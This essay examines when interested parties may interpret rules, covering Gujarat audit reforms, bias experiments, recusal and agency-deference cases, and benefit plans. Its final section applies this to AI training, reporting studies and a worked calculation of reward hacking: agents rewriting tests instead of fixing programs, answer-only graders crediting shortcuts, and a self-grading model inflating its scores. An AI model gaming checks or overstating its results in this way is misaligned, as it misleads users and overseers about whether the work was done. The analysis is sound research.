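Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent backcheckers to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. That let them compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

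Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets in boiler smoke. They placed 73 per cent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the backchecks, 59 per cent of readings were over the limit and only 19 per cent fell in that range. Across all the pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

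The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some continued, since 39 per cent of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the backchecks.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest auditors. This supports the average-judge test that American courts apply.

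About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured the plants' actual emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This may be because the regulator seldom closed a plant or cut off its electricity unless the plant was far over the limit. The estimate also partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

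The experiment changed four things at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, because a flat fee does little if plants can still pick lenient auditors, and backchecks do little if a reputation for leniency still brings in business. They have some evidence about the accuracy bonus, which began at the start of the second year. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at that point, but something else may have changed at the same time.

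The bundling limits what we can conclude about judges from the experiment. A judge's fixed salary resembles the flat fee, and allocating cases by lot resembles the random assignment of auditors. But the backchecks and the bonus also gave auditors a stake in being accurate, and both depended on someone being able to go back and measure the same chimney. Nobody can measure what "uses a firearm" means. An appeal court can overrule a judge's reading, but only by substituting another reading.

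The Gujarat experiment is also about reporting facts. An auditor who writes down a figure for a chimney he never tested has made the number up, not misunderstood the pollution standard. The experiment shows that people report differently when their income depends on the report, but it doesn't show that they come to believe what they report.

### Would training protect a judge?

The regulator required each four-member audit team to hold degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and recertified the teams every two years. These qualifications did not prevent false reports. Judges might still object that auditors and students are poor stand-ins for them, because auditors are trained in measurement, while a judge's training is partly in impartiality and judges spend years learning to put their own wishes aside.

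Legal training has also had little effect in the available tests. In an earlier round of their surveys, Farnsworth and colleagues questioned students at the start and end of their first year of law school and found no significant difference in how much preferences affected their readings, though one year is a short time. Stark and Milyavsky randomly assigned 468 students from twelve American law schools to represent the plaintiff or the defendant in a simulated injury case, to test whether people who dislike ambiguity are more prone to bias. They built on earlier findings that practising lawyers, like law students, tend to be overconfident and self-serving in their judgments of fairness when they represent a side. But representing a side is a lawyer's job, so these results may exaggerate how biased a judge would be.

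Katz, a researcher at Bar-Ilan University, ran two experiments that came closer to a judge's task, with 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners. Sympathy for a litigant, which is a preference rather than a stake, swayed their decisions about the law. It swayed them less when they were told to follow the plain meaning of the text instead of the legislature's intention or policy considerations. This finding is in tension with the answers of Farnsworth's students, who followed their preferences closely even when asked about ordinary meaning.

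Farnsworth and colleagues had only voting records as evidence about judges themselves. In criminal cases since 1953 that divided the U.S. Supreme Court, they compared how often each justice voted for the government in constitutional cases and in cases about statutes or rules. The correlation between the two rates was 0.94. It is hard to name a theory of interpretation that would make a justice equally favourable to the government under such different texts. The researchers accept that other factors explain some of the votes, and they use the figures only to cast doubt on the idea that judges are immune to bias.

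None of these studies gave a sitting judge a stake in the answer, and researchers could hardly pay real judges according to who wins. Judicial training may weaken the effect of a stake, but the studies give little reason to rely on it. Babcock and colleagues also doubt that people learn to correct the bias through experience. A litigant would have to lose many trials to discover it, and then blame her own judgment instead of the judge's. A judge whose reading is final has even less chance to learn, because no higher court will correct her.

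### Good faith and warnings

People can be biased without acting in bad faith. The auditors in Gujarat probably knew that their figures were false. But the students in the bargaining experiments lost money or marks when they guessed badly and still guessed in their own favour, and the law students were explicitly told to set their preferences aside. In an earlier survey, Farnsworth and colleagues also found that students with strong preferences were much less likely to call a statute ambiguous. Such a reader sees only one reading, so she may not feel that she is choosing the convenient one.

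In one of their earlier experiments, Babcock and colleagues told students about the bias. This did not reduce the bias or make the pairs more likely to settle. The students expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

Having people list the weaknesses in their own case worked better than a warning alone. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock and colleagues tested 98 business students in 49 pairs. In 23 pairs, both students had to make this list after reading the file. The plaintiffs' guesses about the award exceeded the defendants' by an average of $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in the other 26. Ninety-six per cent of the pairs that made lists settled, compared with 65 per cent of the others. The samples were small, and the instructions also warned that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case. But writing the list probably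 made the difference, because a warning alone had failed before.

The students who wrote these lists were parties trying to predict what a neutral judge would do. An interested judge could make a similar list of objections to the reading that favours her, but she would also decide how much each objection counts.

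## When does law let an interested party interpret anyway?

Most people who interpret a rule have a stake in what it means. A taxpayer fills in her own return, an employer decides whether the law requires overtime pay, and an official decides whether a new porch needs a permit, even if the official's office collects the fee. None of them has to step aside, and a disinterested person reviews their interpretation only if somebody challenges the result.

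First readers still face limits. Under the U.S. tax code, a taxpayer who substantially understates her tax may owe a penalty of 20 per cent of the shortfall unless she had "substantial authority" for her reading. This means roughly that the statutes, rulings and cases supporting it are substantial compared with those against it. If her support was weaker but still reasonable, she can generally avoid the penalty only if she disclosed the doubtful item to the tax authority. So she may choose a reading that favours her, but she has a reason to disclose her weaker readings to officials who can correct them.

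Employers have a different incentive, because although they make the first reading of the federal wage law, following the U.S. Labor Department's reading is safer than relying on their own. The department, which doesn't pay the employer's wages bill, publishes its interpretations, and National Law Review's *DOL Pulls the Plug on Plan to Move FLSA Interpretations* (2026) explains that employers can rely on them for a good-faith defence.

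Law often lets an interested party interpret because a neutral interpreter would cost too much. Vermeule points out that players at local tennis tournaments call their own lines until the final rounds, since a referee for every match would be too expensive. Each player has some reason to be fair because the other can retaliate with bad calls. That threat weakens as the match nears its end, so Vermeule expects the calls to become more self-serving. Taxpayers, who apply tax law to their own returns, face a stronger check because an auditor can reopen the return.

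### Vermeule's case against the maxim

The harder cases are those where an interested party has the last word, or nearly so. Vermeule argues that American public law is full of them. Legislators often draw the boundaries of their own districts and set their own pay. Judges decide how far judges' powers extend, and usually rule on their own recusal. He concludes that the maxim is little more than a reminder that impartiality is sometimes valuable. Anyone who invokes it still has to show that the conflict is avoidable and that avoiding it would do more good than harm.

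Some conflicts of interest can't be removed by giving the decision to someone else, because the new decision-maker has the same conflict. In *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* (1816), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether it could review state courts' rulings on federal law. Either way, judges would settle the extent of their own power, federal judges if it could and state judges if it couldn't. Justice Story wrote that the final decision must rest somewhere, and that whoever holds it may abuse it. Vermeule follows the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron in applying the same reasoning to courts that strike down legislation. Defenders of that practice say a legislature should not judge the limits of its own power, but a court that judges those limits also sets the limits of its own power.

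In other cases an impartial body is possible in principle, but politicians interfere with it. Arizona gave the job of drawing districts to an independent commission. In 2011 the governor and the state senate removed its chair, whom the governor accused of favouring the Democrats.

Even where an impartial decision-maker is available, using one may sacrifice too much, including expertise. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld a state medical board that investigated doctors, had charges brought against them and then decided the charges, much as the censors of the College of Physicians had done with Bonham. The Court thought that a general ban on combining these jobs would invalidate too many procedures that were working well. Vermeule thinks the conflict between expertise and impartiality is chronic, because people with a stake in a subject have the most reason to learn about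 it. Choosing the best-informed decision-makers therefore often means choosing interested ones.

An institution can also lose its independence when an outsider decides matters in which it has an interest. At the 1787 Constitutional Convention, Madison said it would be indecent for members of Congress to put their hands into the public purse for the sake of their own pockets. But he also opposed letting the states pay them, because that would make them dependent on the states. He proposed tying their pay to the price of wheat or something similar. The convention let Congress set its own pay instead. Several delegates thought the risk of self-dealing was low, and one, Roger Sherman, feared that members would pay themselves too little.

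The third drawback of barring interested parties is the loss of what Vermeule calls energy, an institution's readiness to act. The Constitutional Convention let the president pardon traitors even though one delegate objected that the traitors might be the president's own instruments. Alexander Hamilton defended the choice, arguing that a quick pardon might end a rebellion while Congress was still assembling.

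The delegates took steps to limit these risks. The pardon power does not extend to impeachment, so a president who pardons his accomplices can still lose his office. Each house of Congress can expel its own members, but Madison persuaded the convention to require a two-thirds vote, which makes it harder for a majority to expel its opponents. In both cases the interested party kept the power to decide, but the drafters limited the damage it could do. Vermeule calls such devices substitute protections.

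### Does a narrower rule survive?

A defender of the maxim could concede most of these examples and treat it as a strict rule only for judges who are parties to a case or have a direct financial interest in it. Districting, congressional pay and the other examples would then be ordinary conflicts of interest, to be weighed against other considerations.

Vermeule rejects this defence for two main reasons. First, it would leave out Bonham's case, the most famous precedent, because the College's share of the fines presumably went to its treasury and not to the censors personally. Second, federal judges break even the narrow rule when they decide lawsuits about federal judges' salaries.

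The first reason is not very strong. A legal rule can be sound without the case that made it famous, and *Tumey* and *Dimes* support a strict rule about judges' money without relying on Coke. The second depends on how large the exception is. Vermeule contrasts the maxim, whose exceptions are numerous and vague, with the ban on intentional killing, which has a few well-defined exceptions such as self-defence. That seems right about public law as a whole, but for judges with money at stake, the main exception is also well defined, since it applies only when nobody else can hear the case. The narrower rule therefore seems to hold in courtrooms. It offers little guidance about government agencies and benefit plans, where somebody has to do the weighing Vermeule recommends.

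### When every judge has the same interest

The U.S. Constitution provides that a federal judge's pay "shall not be diminished" while the judge is in office. In the late 1970s federal law gave judges and other senior officials automatic cost-of-living raises, and in four successive years Congress passed laws to stop or reduce them. Thirteen trial judges sued on behalf of federal judges generally, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *United States v. Will* (1980).

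Every judge who might hear the case had an interest in it, and the recusal statute, section 455, makes no express exception for that situation. The Court heard the case anyway, under the rule of necessity. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) quotes a short version of the rule, "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified". The justices traced it to a 1430 decision that allowed the Chancellor of Oxford to judge a case in which he was a party because there was no provision for appointing another judge.

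Before relying on necessity, the U.S. Supreme Court looked for substitute judges. Normally a disqualified trial judge hands the case to a colleague, and if too few justices can sit, the chief justice can send some appeals down to a court of appeals. Neither step would have helped, because the colleagues and the appeal judges had the same interest. The Court accepted that even the trial judge had an interest in the outcome, although he had joined the bench too late to belong to the groups suing over the first two years.

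The Court reasoned that Congress wrote section 455 to give litigants a fair forum, and that disqualifying every judge would leave these litigants with none. It added that the pay clause exists for the public's benefit. Hamilton had warned that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will", and a Congress that could cut judges' pay could put pressure on them.

The justices then had to interpret the clause that protected their own salaries and decide whether Congress "diminishes" a judge's pay by cancelling a raise provided for in an earlier law. They held that it does so only if the raise has already taken effect. The judges therefore won for the two years in which the cancelling law came on or after 1 October, when the raises began, and lost for the other two. In one of the years they lost, the president had signed the law on 30 September, one day before the raise was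 due.

The justices' interest may still have influenced this split result, since a disinterested court might have rejected all four claims. However, the line they drew depends on a date that anyone can check, and it cost them a 7.1 per cent raise in one of the years. Vermeule doubts that necessity required a decision. Federal courts decline cases for many other reasons, and the judges could have taken their complaint to Congress. But if the Court had declined, Congress, which is also an interested party, would have become the final interpreter of a clause meant to restrain it.

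### Agencies that read their own regulations

In the United States, Congress often authorises an agency to write regulations that bind the public like a statute. If a regulation is unclear, the agency that wrote it usually has a view on what it means and is often a party to the dispute.

*Auer v. Robbins* (1997) gave its name to the rule that courts should generally accept an agency's reading of its own regulation. St. Louis police sergeants and a lieutenant had claimed overtime pay, and their claim depended on a Labor Department regulation about who counts as a salaried employee. The department explained its reading in a brief the Supreme Court had requested. The Court treated that reading as controlling because it was not plainly wrong or inconsistent with the regulation. The department had no financial stake in the case because it did not owe the overtime, but courts also applied the rule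 when an agency was defending its own decisions.

The legal scholar John Manning had attacked this kind of deference a year earlier, in *Constitutional Structure and Judicial Deference to Agency Interpretations of Agency Rules* (1996). He argued that Congress loses control when it writes a vague statute, because somebody else decides what the statute means. An agency that can count on deference keeps control when it writes a vague regulation, because it will later decide what the regulation means. It can then change course without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires, and the people bound by the regulation get less warning. Manning wanted courts to interpret regulations independently and give an agency's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserved.

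The Supreme Court considered the objection in a dispute over the word "relevant". Midpage's case summary, *Kisor v. Wilkie*, recounts that James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, applied for disability benefits in 1982 and the Department of Veterans Affairs turned him down. He applied again in 2006 and succeeded, but the department paid him only from that year. Newly found service records could have moved the date back if they were "relevant". The department took this to mean relevant to the reason for the original refusal, and found that his records were not. That reading saved the department more than twenty years of back payments, and the appeals court deferred to it.

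In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a five-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court kept *Auer* but narrowed it. A judge must first use all the ordinary tools of interpretation, including the regulation's text, structure, history and purpose, and may consider deferring only if real ambiguity remains. The agency's reading must also be reasonable, and the judge must look at how the agency arrived at it. The conditions listed in a law firm's summary (Faegre Drinker, 2019) include that the reading reflect "fair and considered judgment", not an excuse devised after the fact, and that it not take people by unfair surprise. The Court sent Kisor's case back because the appeals court had deferred too quickly. In 2020 the appeals court decided, without deferring, that the department's reading was the only one the regulation allowed, and Kisor lost.

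Justice Kagan, who wrote the main opinion, also answered Manning. Courthouse News Service reported her view that there is "no real evidence" that agencies write vague regulations to gain power later. She argued that they have a stronger reason to write clearly, since people comply better with rules they understand. Daniel Walters supports her view in *The Self-Delegation False Alarm* (2019). He studied the wording of federal rules from 1982 to 2016 and found no measurable increase in vagueness in response to *Auer*. This weakens Manning's claim about drafting, but agencies could still exploit vagueness that arose by accident, which was Kisor's complaint.

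Kagan also compared a regulation to an unclear e-mail, where the reader would naturally ask the writer what it meant. That is sensible if the writer has no stake in the answer, but few people would let the other party to a contract decide afterwards what its e-mail had promised. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), Justice Gorsuch objected that *Auer* makes judges accept an agency's interpretation even when it isn't "the best and fairest reading".

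How much *Kisor* has changed depends on the lower courts. In *The End of Administrative Pragmatism?*, Hammond and Walker (2026) reviewed every judicial decision that cited it in its first five years and concluded that those courts had not embraced Kagan's approach. Some do apply it strictly. *Fifth Circuit Applies Kisor, Declines To Defer To BSEE's Offshore Facility Classification* (2026), by the law firm Liskow, describes a dispute over inspection fees for oil installations off Louisiana. The agency's regulation treats a central installation and its satellites as one facility, unless the individual installations are complex enough to justify separating them. The agency counted 18 small well structures as separate facilities because no walkway joined them to the central one, so each owed a separate $17,000 fee.

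The agency's regional supervisor admitted that he had not evaluated any of the 18 individually. In November 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the classification and cancelled $646,000 in fees. The agency had pointed to its longstanding practice, but the court replied that the agency could not "acquire regulatory power through adverse possession", the doctrine that lets a long-term squatter come to own land.

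### Deference after *Loper Bright*

For forty years under *Chevron* (1984), courts also deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which gave federal courts the final say over statutes that agencies administer (Alicea 2026, *A Look At Loper Bright's Uneven Effect On Immigration Law*). An agency's view can still persuade a judge, but the judge must decide independently.

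The result is odd if one accepts Manning's reasoning. An agency interpreting a statute is reading words that Congress chose, whereas an agency interpreting its own regulation is reading words it wrote itself, so deference on regulations should have ended first. Instead, Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court to Revisit Stinson Deference* observes that the *Loper Bright* opinion suggested it would leave *Kisor* alone. The practical change may be smaller than the change in principle. Center for Progressive Reform's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* describes an emerging consensus that *Loper Bright* has affected the results of cases less than people expected. Both organisations campaign on these questions, from opposite sides.

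The Supreme Court has since taken up a case about another body that interprets its own rules. The U.S. Sentencing Commission writes guidelines that federal judges consult at sentencing, along with commentary on what the guidelines mean. Bloomberg Government's *Justices to Consider Deference Courts Owe to Sentencing Guidance* (2026) reported that Kendrick Beaird faced a higher sentencing range for illegally possessing a gun because his handgun had a 17-round magazine. The guideline refers to a "large capacity magazine" without giving a number, and the commentary defines it as one holding more than 15 rounds. Under *Stinson v. United States* (1993), judges must follow the commentary unless it is inconsistent with the guideline.

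The commission earns nothing from longer sentences, but it does gain power. *NCLA to SCOTUS* (New Civil Liberties Alliance, 2026), a statement from a group that wants *Stinson* overturned, points out that changes to the guidelines require public comment and review by Congress, while the commission can change the commentary by itself. This is Manning's point about avoiding procedure, and it holds even if nobody wrote the guideline vaguely on purpose. The Justice Department agreed with Beaird that *Stinson* no longer sets the standard, so the Court appointed an outside lawyer to defend it. *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* (Bantz, 2026) reports that at the October 2026 hearing the justices seemed sceptical of ending deference, and some worried that thousands of defendants would ask for new sentences.

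### Benefit plans that decide their own bills

Private companies can have a more direct stake. Many American workers get disability, health or severance benefits through a plan their employer sets up. An administrator interprets the plan and decides who qualifies. If the administrator also pays the benefits, it saves money each time it refuses a claim.

In 1980 the tyre company Firestone sold five plastics plants, and most of the roughly 500 salaried employees kept their jobs under the new owner. Firestone's plan promised severance pay to employees released because of "a reduction in work force", and some of them claimed it because Firestone's workforce had shrunk. Firestone, which ran the plan and paid benefits from its own funds, replied that the sale was not a "reduction in work force" as the plan meant it. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a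 court interprets a plan afresh unless the plan gives its administrator discretion to interpret it. If the plan does, the court intervenes only when the administrator has abused that discretion, and it considers any conflict of interest as a factor in deciding whether there was abuse.

Many employers responded by writing the discretion into the plans, which they draft themselves. The interested party could thus choose a weaker form of review for its own decisions.

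*Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Glenn* (2008) concerned a plan with such a clause. The insurer MetLife both decided and paid claims under Sears's disability plan. It paid Wanda Glenn, a Sears employee with a serious heart condition, for two years and urged her to apply for government disability benefits. She did, and the government found that she could not do any job. Most of the government's back payment went to MetLife to offset what it had already paid her. MetLife then refused to continue her benefits, saying she could do sedentary work.

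An appeals court overturned the refusal and the Supreme Court agreed. Justice Breyer wrote that an insurer that both decides claims and pays them has a conflict of interest, which judges should weigh along with the other circumstances. He said the conflict could tip a close case. It should count for more if the insurer had a history of biased decisions, and perhaps for almost nothing if the insurer had kept its claims staff apart from its finance staff or penalised inaccurate decisions whichever side they favoured. MetLife had profited from the government's finding and then ignored it. It had also stressed a medical report that supported refusal, played down others, and failed to give its own experts all the evidence.

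Chief Justice Roberts, who agreed with the result, would have counted the conflict only where evidence showed that it had affected the decision. He complained that the majority's approach left the conflict's weight unclear. Like the test that courts refuse to use for judges, his requires a finding about motive. The majority's test falls between disqualifying the administrator and ignoring its interest. Employers do not have to offer these plans, and some might stop if a stricter rule required an outsider to decide every claim. But under the majority's test, a claimant cannot know in advance how much the conflict will help her.

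### What can take the place of separation?

The main safeguard in these cases is later review by someone without the interest, though no such reviewer existed in *Will*. Review works only if somebody asks for it. An oil company with $646,000 at stake will sue, but a worker who has lost a few hundred dollars probably won't. The reviewer also needs access to what the first reader knew and the freedom to disagree. Deference reduces that freedom, so a court that defers to an interested reader is a weaker safeguard.

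Published reasons make review easier. Federal law requires benefit plans to tell claimants in writing why they refused a claim. An approach older than *Auer* still governs the Labor Department's wage guidance, and under it the weight of an agency's reading depends partly on how thorough it is and whether it fits what the agency said before. An agency that changes its reading whenever money is at stake leaves a record of the changes. Reasons help only if they are given before the dispute and someone compares them with the evidence and with earlier decisions. Such a comparison exposed MetLife's treatment of the medical reports. Published reasons are less effective against sincere bias, because an interpreter who has persuaded herself can usually write a persuasive explanation.

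Under a maxim called *contra proferentem*, courts can also read doubtful terms against the party that wrote them, and they often do so with insurance policies. This reverses the incentive that worried Manning, because the drafter loses by being vague. Criminal law has a similar rule, the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a penal statute in the defendant's favour. Both rules settle doubts against one side without making the reading more accurate, and they are easiest to justify when that side could have written the text more clearly.

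A rule that reads doubtful text against its drafter needs a neutral person to decide that the text is doubtful. An interested reader, like Farnsworth's more partisan law students, may honestly see no doubt. Several appeals courts have also declined to apply the rule to benefit plans that give the administrator discretion to interpret them. A clause granting that discretion can therefore remove this protection as well as weaken court review.

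Internal walls separate people within one organisation. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how federal agencies work, bars the staff who investigate and prosecute a case from judging it. Breyer's suggestion that insurers keep claims staff away from finance staff has the same purpose. A wall does little if the people behind it still earn more by refusing claims, so their pay and promotion must not depend on the result. Breyer's other suggestion, penalising errors in either direction, requires someone to find the errors, as the backcheckers did in Gujarat. Outsiders also need a way to confirm that the wall exists.

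The separation of conflicting roles within an organization usually stops below the top. Vermeule notes that the Administrative Procedure Act exempts an agency's heads from its separation requirement, so they may order an investigation and later decide the resulting case. An insurer has a similar difficulty, because at some level one executive is responsible for both the claims department and the profits.

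## How can training give an AI system a stake in its own reading?

An insurer that rules on its own customers' claims keeps the money it refuses to pay. An AI system has no money to keep, so any stake it has in what its instructions mean has to come from how its developers score it. The three arrangements to consider are an outside grader scoring what the system did, the system grading itself, and the system working for a user with no grader.

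### Who grades the work

In the coding example, the agent makes the first reading of "make the tests pass" and an outside grader makes the final one, but a grader can check very little. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a grader checks only the final answer to a mathematics or science problem. One problem was to find the six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. A model estimated that the primes must lie near 200,162, tested the odd numbers around there and multiplied candidates until one set matched. It got full marks without using the number theory the problem's setters intended.

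Across the leading models that Ren and colleagues tested, shortcuts such as guessing or trial and error produced between 8.2 and 44.1 per cent of the answers credited as correct. Shortcuts became more common as the problems got harder, rising from 2.2 per cent on ordinary problems to 37.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Whether searching among numbers of the right size is a sensible way to find primes or a shortcut depends on what the task asked for, and a grader that checks only the answer accepts it without anyone having considered the question. These were tests of finished models, so no reward depended on them, but a developer who trained a model with the same check would be rewarding the shortcuts.

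If the system grades itself, it makes both the first reading and the final one. Developers already have models criticise their own work to produce training data. Africa and Ting (2025) tested an extreme version of this practice in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They trained two small language models to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In one setup, the model answered, graded its answer between 0 and 1, and received that grade as its reward. In another, it also graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of the answer.

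If claiming full marks always earns a reward of 1, and honest work earns at most some lower average r, then claiming full marks earns at least 1 − r more on average. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, behaved as this predicts on the summaries. Its reward climbed to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed around 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward, its accuracy was about 0.20.

Self-grades on the summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it had no effect, so more than half of the overconfidence did not come from the stake. On film reviews, the excess was only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. Africa and Ting suggest that an ambiguous task makes inflation more attractive, which would fit the *Aetna* case, where Justice Embry's vote was worth most to him because the law was unsettled. However, a model that gets most answers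 right has little room to overrate itself, which could produce the same pattern.

Once a company deploys a system, its work may have no grader. Developers normally leave the system unchanged while it serves users, so no reward follows from what it does. A user who checks the work makes the final reading, and if she doesn't check it, the system's own reading stands. The system is then like a mayor whose village paid him for convictions for years and has now stopped. If the developer later scores records of this work and trains on them, the work still has an outside grader, but the grading happens later.

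In the table, a system "gains" when its behaviour earns a higher score and training makes similar behaviour more likely.

| Reader | Who makes the final reading | Who gains by the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried judge | The judge, or a higher court on appeal | One of the parties |
| Mayor paid on conviction | The mayor, or a higher court on appeal | The mayor, if he convicts |
| Taxpayer | The tax authority or a court, if either checks | The taxpayer, if her tax is lower |
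| System with an outside grader | The grader | The system, if one reading scores better |
| System that grades itself | The system | The system |
| Deployed system with no grader | The user if she checks, otherwise the system | No reward follows, but earlier rewards shaped the system |

### Judge or party?

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) argues that AI models are closely analogous to judges. A judge finds patterns in earlier cases and extends them to a new one, and a model does something similar with its training data. When several answers fit the earlier cases equally well, a judge chooses between them by turning to justice, policy or principle, and developers try to give models values that serve the same purpose. Caputo concludes that models are already acting like judges when they interpret language and choose between courses of action.

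His comparison is about how judges and models reach decisions. It is weaker when applied to the rule against judging one's own cause, because that rule depends on the reader's position. A judge decides between two other people, while a coding agent in training decides what its own task requires, carries it out, and then receives a score. The agent's position is closer to that of the taxpayer, who doesn't have to recuse herself because a disinterested official can check her reading later.

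The agent faces a weaker check than the taxpayer does. A grader that only runs the tests is like a tax office that checks only whether the figures on the return add up. The threat of a penalty also gives the taxpayer a reason to disclose a doubtful reading, but the agent has no such reason unless its developers build one into the reward.

A system that grades itself is in the mayor's position. A deployed system whose user doesn't check its work is somewhere in between, because it makes the final decision about what the user's instruction means but no longer receives anything for its choice. So the same agent can be a party during training and something close to a judge once people rely on it, and it then judges with habits it formed as a party.

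### How a narrow reading spreads

A small calculation shows how outside grading can produce such habits. Suppose the agent sometimes reads "make the tests pass" narrowly and rewrites the tests, and sometimes reads it as the user intended and tries to repair the program. The tests pass 95 per cent of the time when it rewrites them, but only 40 per cent of the time when it tries to repair the program, because the fault is hard to find. The grader returns 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't.

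Let p be the share of attempts in which the agent takes the narrow reading. Its average reward, J, is then

J = 0.95p + 0.40(1 − p) = 0.40 + 0.55p

The 0.55 is the difference between the two success rates, and it measures the size of the agent's stake in the narrow reading.

Training changes p indirectly, by adjusting numbers inside the system. In this example there is only one such number, θ (the Greek letter theta), which is the natural logarithm of the odds of the narrow reading:

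θ = ln(p / (1 − p))

When p is 10 per cent, the odds are 1 to 9 and θ is about −2.2. Raising θ makes the narrow reading more common.

The training algorithm works out how steeply J rises as θ rises. This slope, or gradient, is 0.55 × p(1 − p). An ordinary gradient update would move θ in proportion to the slope, which is small when p is close to 0 or 1. A natural-gradient update first divides the slope by a quantity called the Fisher information, which measures how much the agent's behaviour changes when θ changes slightly. Here the Fisher information is p(1 − p), so the division leaves exactly 0.55. The algorithm multiplies that by a step size, η (eta), which the developers choose. With η = 1, each step gives

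new θ = old θ + 0.55

new odds = old odds × e^0.55 ≈ old odds × 1.73

where e, about 2.718, is the base of natural logarithms. Adding to a logarithm multiplies the thing itself, so the odds of the narrow reading grow by 73 per cent at every step.

| Steps | Narrow reading | Tests pass | Program repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 46% | 36% |
| 2 | 25% | 54% | 30% |
| 4 | 50% | 68% | 20% |
| 6 | 75% | 81% | 10% |
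| 8 | 90% | 90% | 4% |

The last column assumes that rewriting the tests never repairs the program. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see it almost double over the eight steps, but the share of attempts that give the user a working program falls from 36 per cent to 4.

In this calculation, the narrow reading spreads because attempts that used it scored better and the training algorithm made such attempts more frequent. The calculation does not include a desire for reward. The agent has one adjustable number and no information about the grader, the score or the algorithm.

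In real training, developers take much smaller steps, estimate the slope from noisy samples and adjust billions of numbers at once. Ordinary gradient updates with the same step size would move in the same direction, but would take about 25 steps to bring the narrow reading to half of all attempts. The agent may also get better at repairing programs, which would shrink the 0.55. Training cannot strengthen a reading that the agent never tries, because multiplying odds of zero leaves them at zero.

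The general pattern appears in practice. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a model in coding environments that rewarded cheating. The model's rate of cheating then rose from 3 to 38 per cent on separate tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions.

### Does the system have to want the reward?

It may seem odd to say that an agent has an interest if it wants nothing. The best argument for that doubt is in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), where the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes what a system is disposed to do but need not become something the system pursues.

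In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever an AI system puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever produced the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the system later learned what the button does and could press it, Turner sees no reason why it would, because training has strengthened its tendency to clear rubbish, not any tendency to press buttons. Pressing the button would also turn it into a system that presses buttons instead of clearing rubbish.

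One reply is that developers select systems for high reward and will therefore end up with systems that seek it. Turner answers that the same argument would wrongly predict that evolution, which selected animals for passing on their genes, produced animals that aim to pass them on. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably comes with it. If the goal in every training task is the only red object, training favours systems that go to red objects as strongly as it favours systems that care about reward.

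Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. A mayor who cared only about his fee would meet an equivalent definition, since he would take the $12 without holding a trial. An agent that habitually rewrites tests might not, because it may have no tendency to give anything up for a higher score. On this view, such an agent has no interest that would require recusal.

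Turner acknowledges limits to the argument. It covers only model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from scores without having the system plan ahead using a model of its surroundings. It also relied on systems knowing nothing about reward early in training. Turner has since conceded that this does not hold for language models, which have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore reason about pleasing the grader early in training, and training can strengthen that reasoning. He still expects that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce systems that pursue reward for its own sake.

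### Motive and selection

The calculation above is compatible with everything in Turner's argument. There can still be a stake, because a reward can slant a reading in two ways. It can act as a motive, when the reader foresees the reward and leans towards the reading that earns it. It can also act as selection pressure, when it determines which readings survive, whether or not the reader foresees it.

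Suppose a county appoints its village judges for a year at a fixed salary and reappoints those whose courts collected the most in fines. Some judges read the liquor law strictly out of conviction, and others read it leniently. The strict judges collect more fines, so they will soon fill the bench even if no judge ever thinks about reappointment. Each of them is sincere, but the county has still made its courts' reading of the law depend on revenue.

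Motive and selection can work together, but evidence can sometimes separate their effects. Plants in Gujarat chose their own pollution auditors, so lenient auditors could have won more work without any of them adjusting a figure on purpose. But selection among audit firms cannot explain why the same firms reported differently under the old and reformed systems, so the auditors seem to have responded to how they were paid.

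Recusal law is designed to address motives. The *Tumey* test concerns temptation, which works only on someone who knows what they could gain. Recusal suits this kind of bias because if an expected payment slants a judge's decision, giving the case to someone who expects none removes the cause.

*Caperton* came closest to dealing with selection, because Blankenship had helped choose the judge who would hear his company's appeal. Someone who spends $3 million on a judicial election may get a judge who already agrees with him and would favour the company without feeling any gratitude. But the majority explained the danger mainly in terms of the judge's motive, a debt of gratitude to Blankenship.

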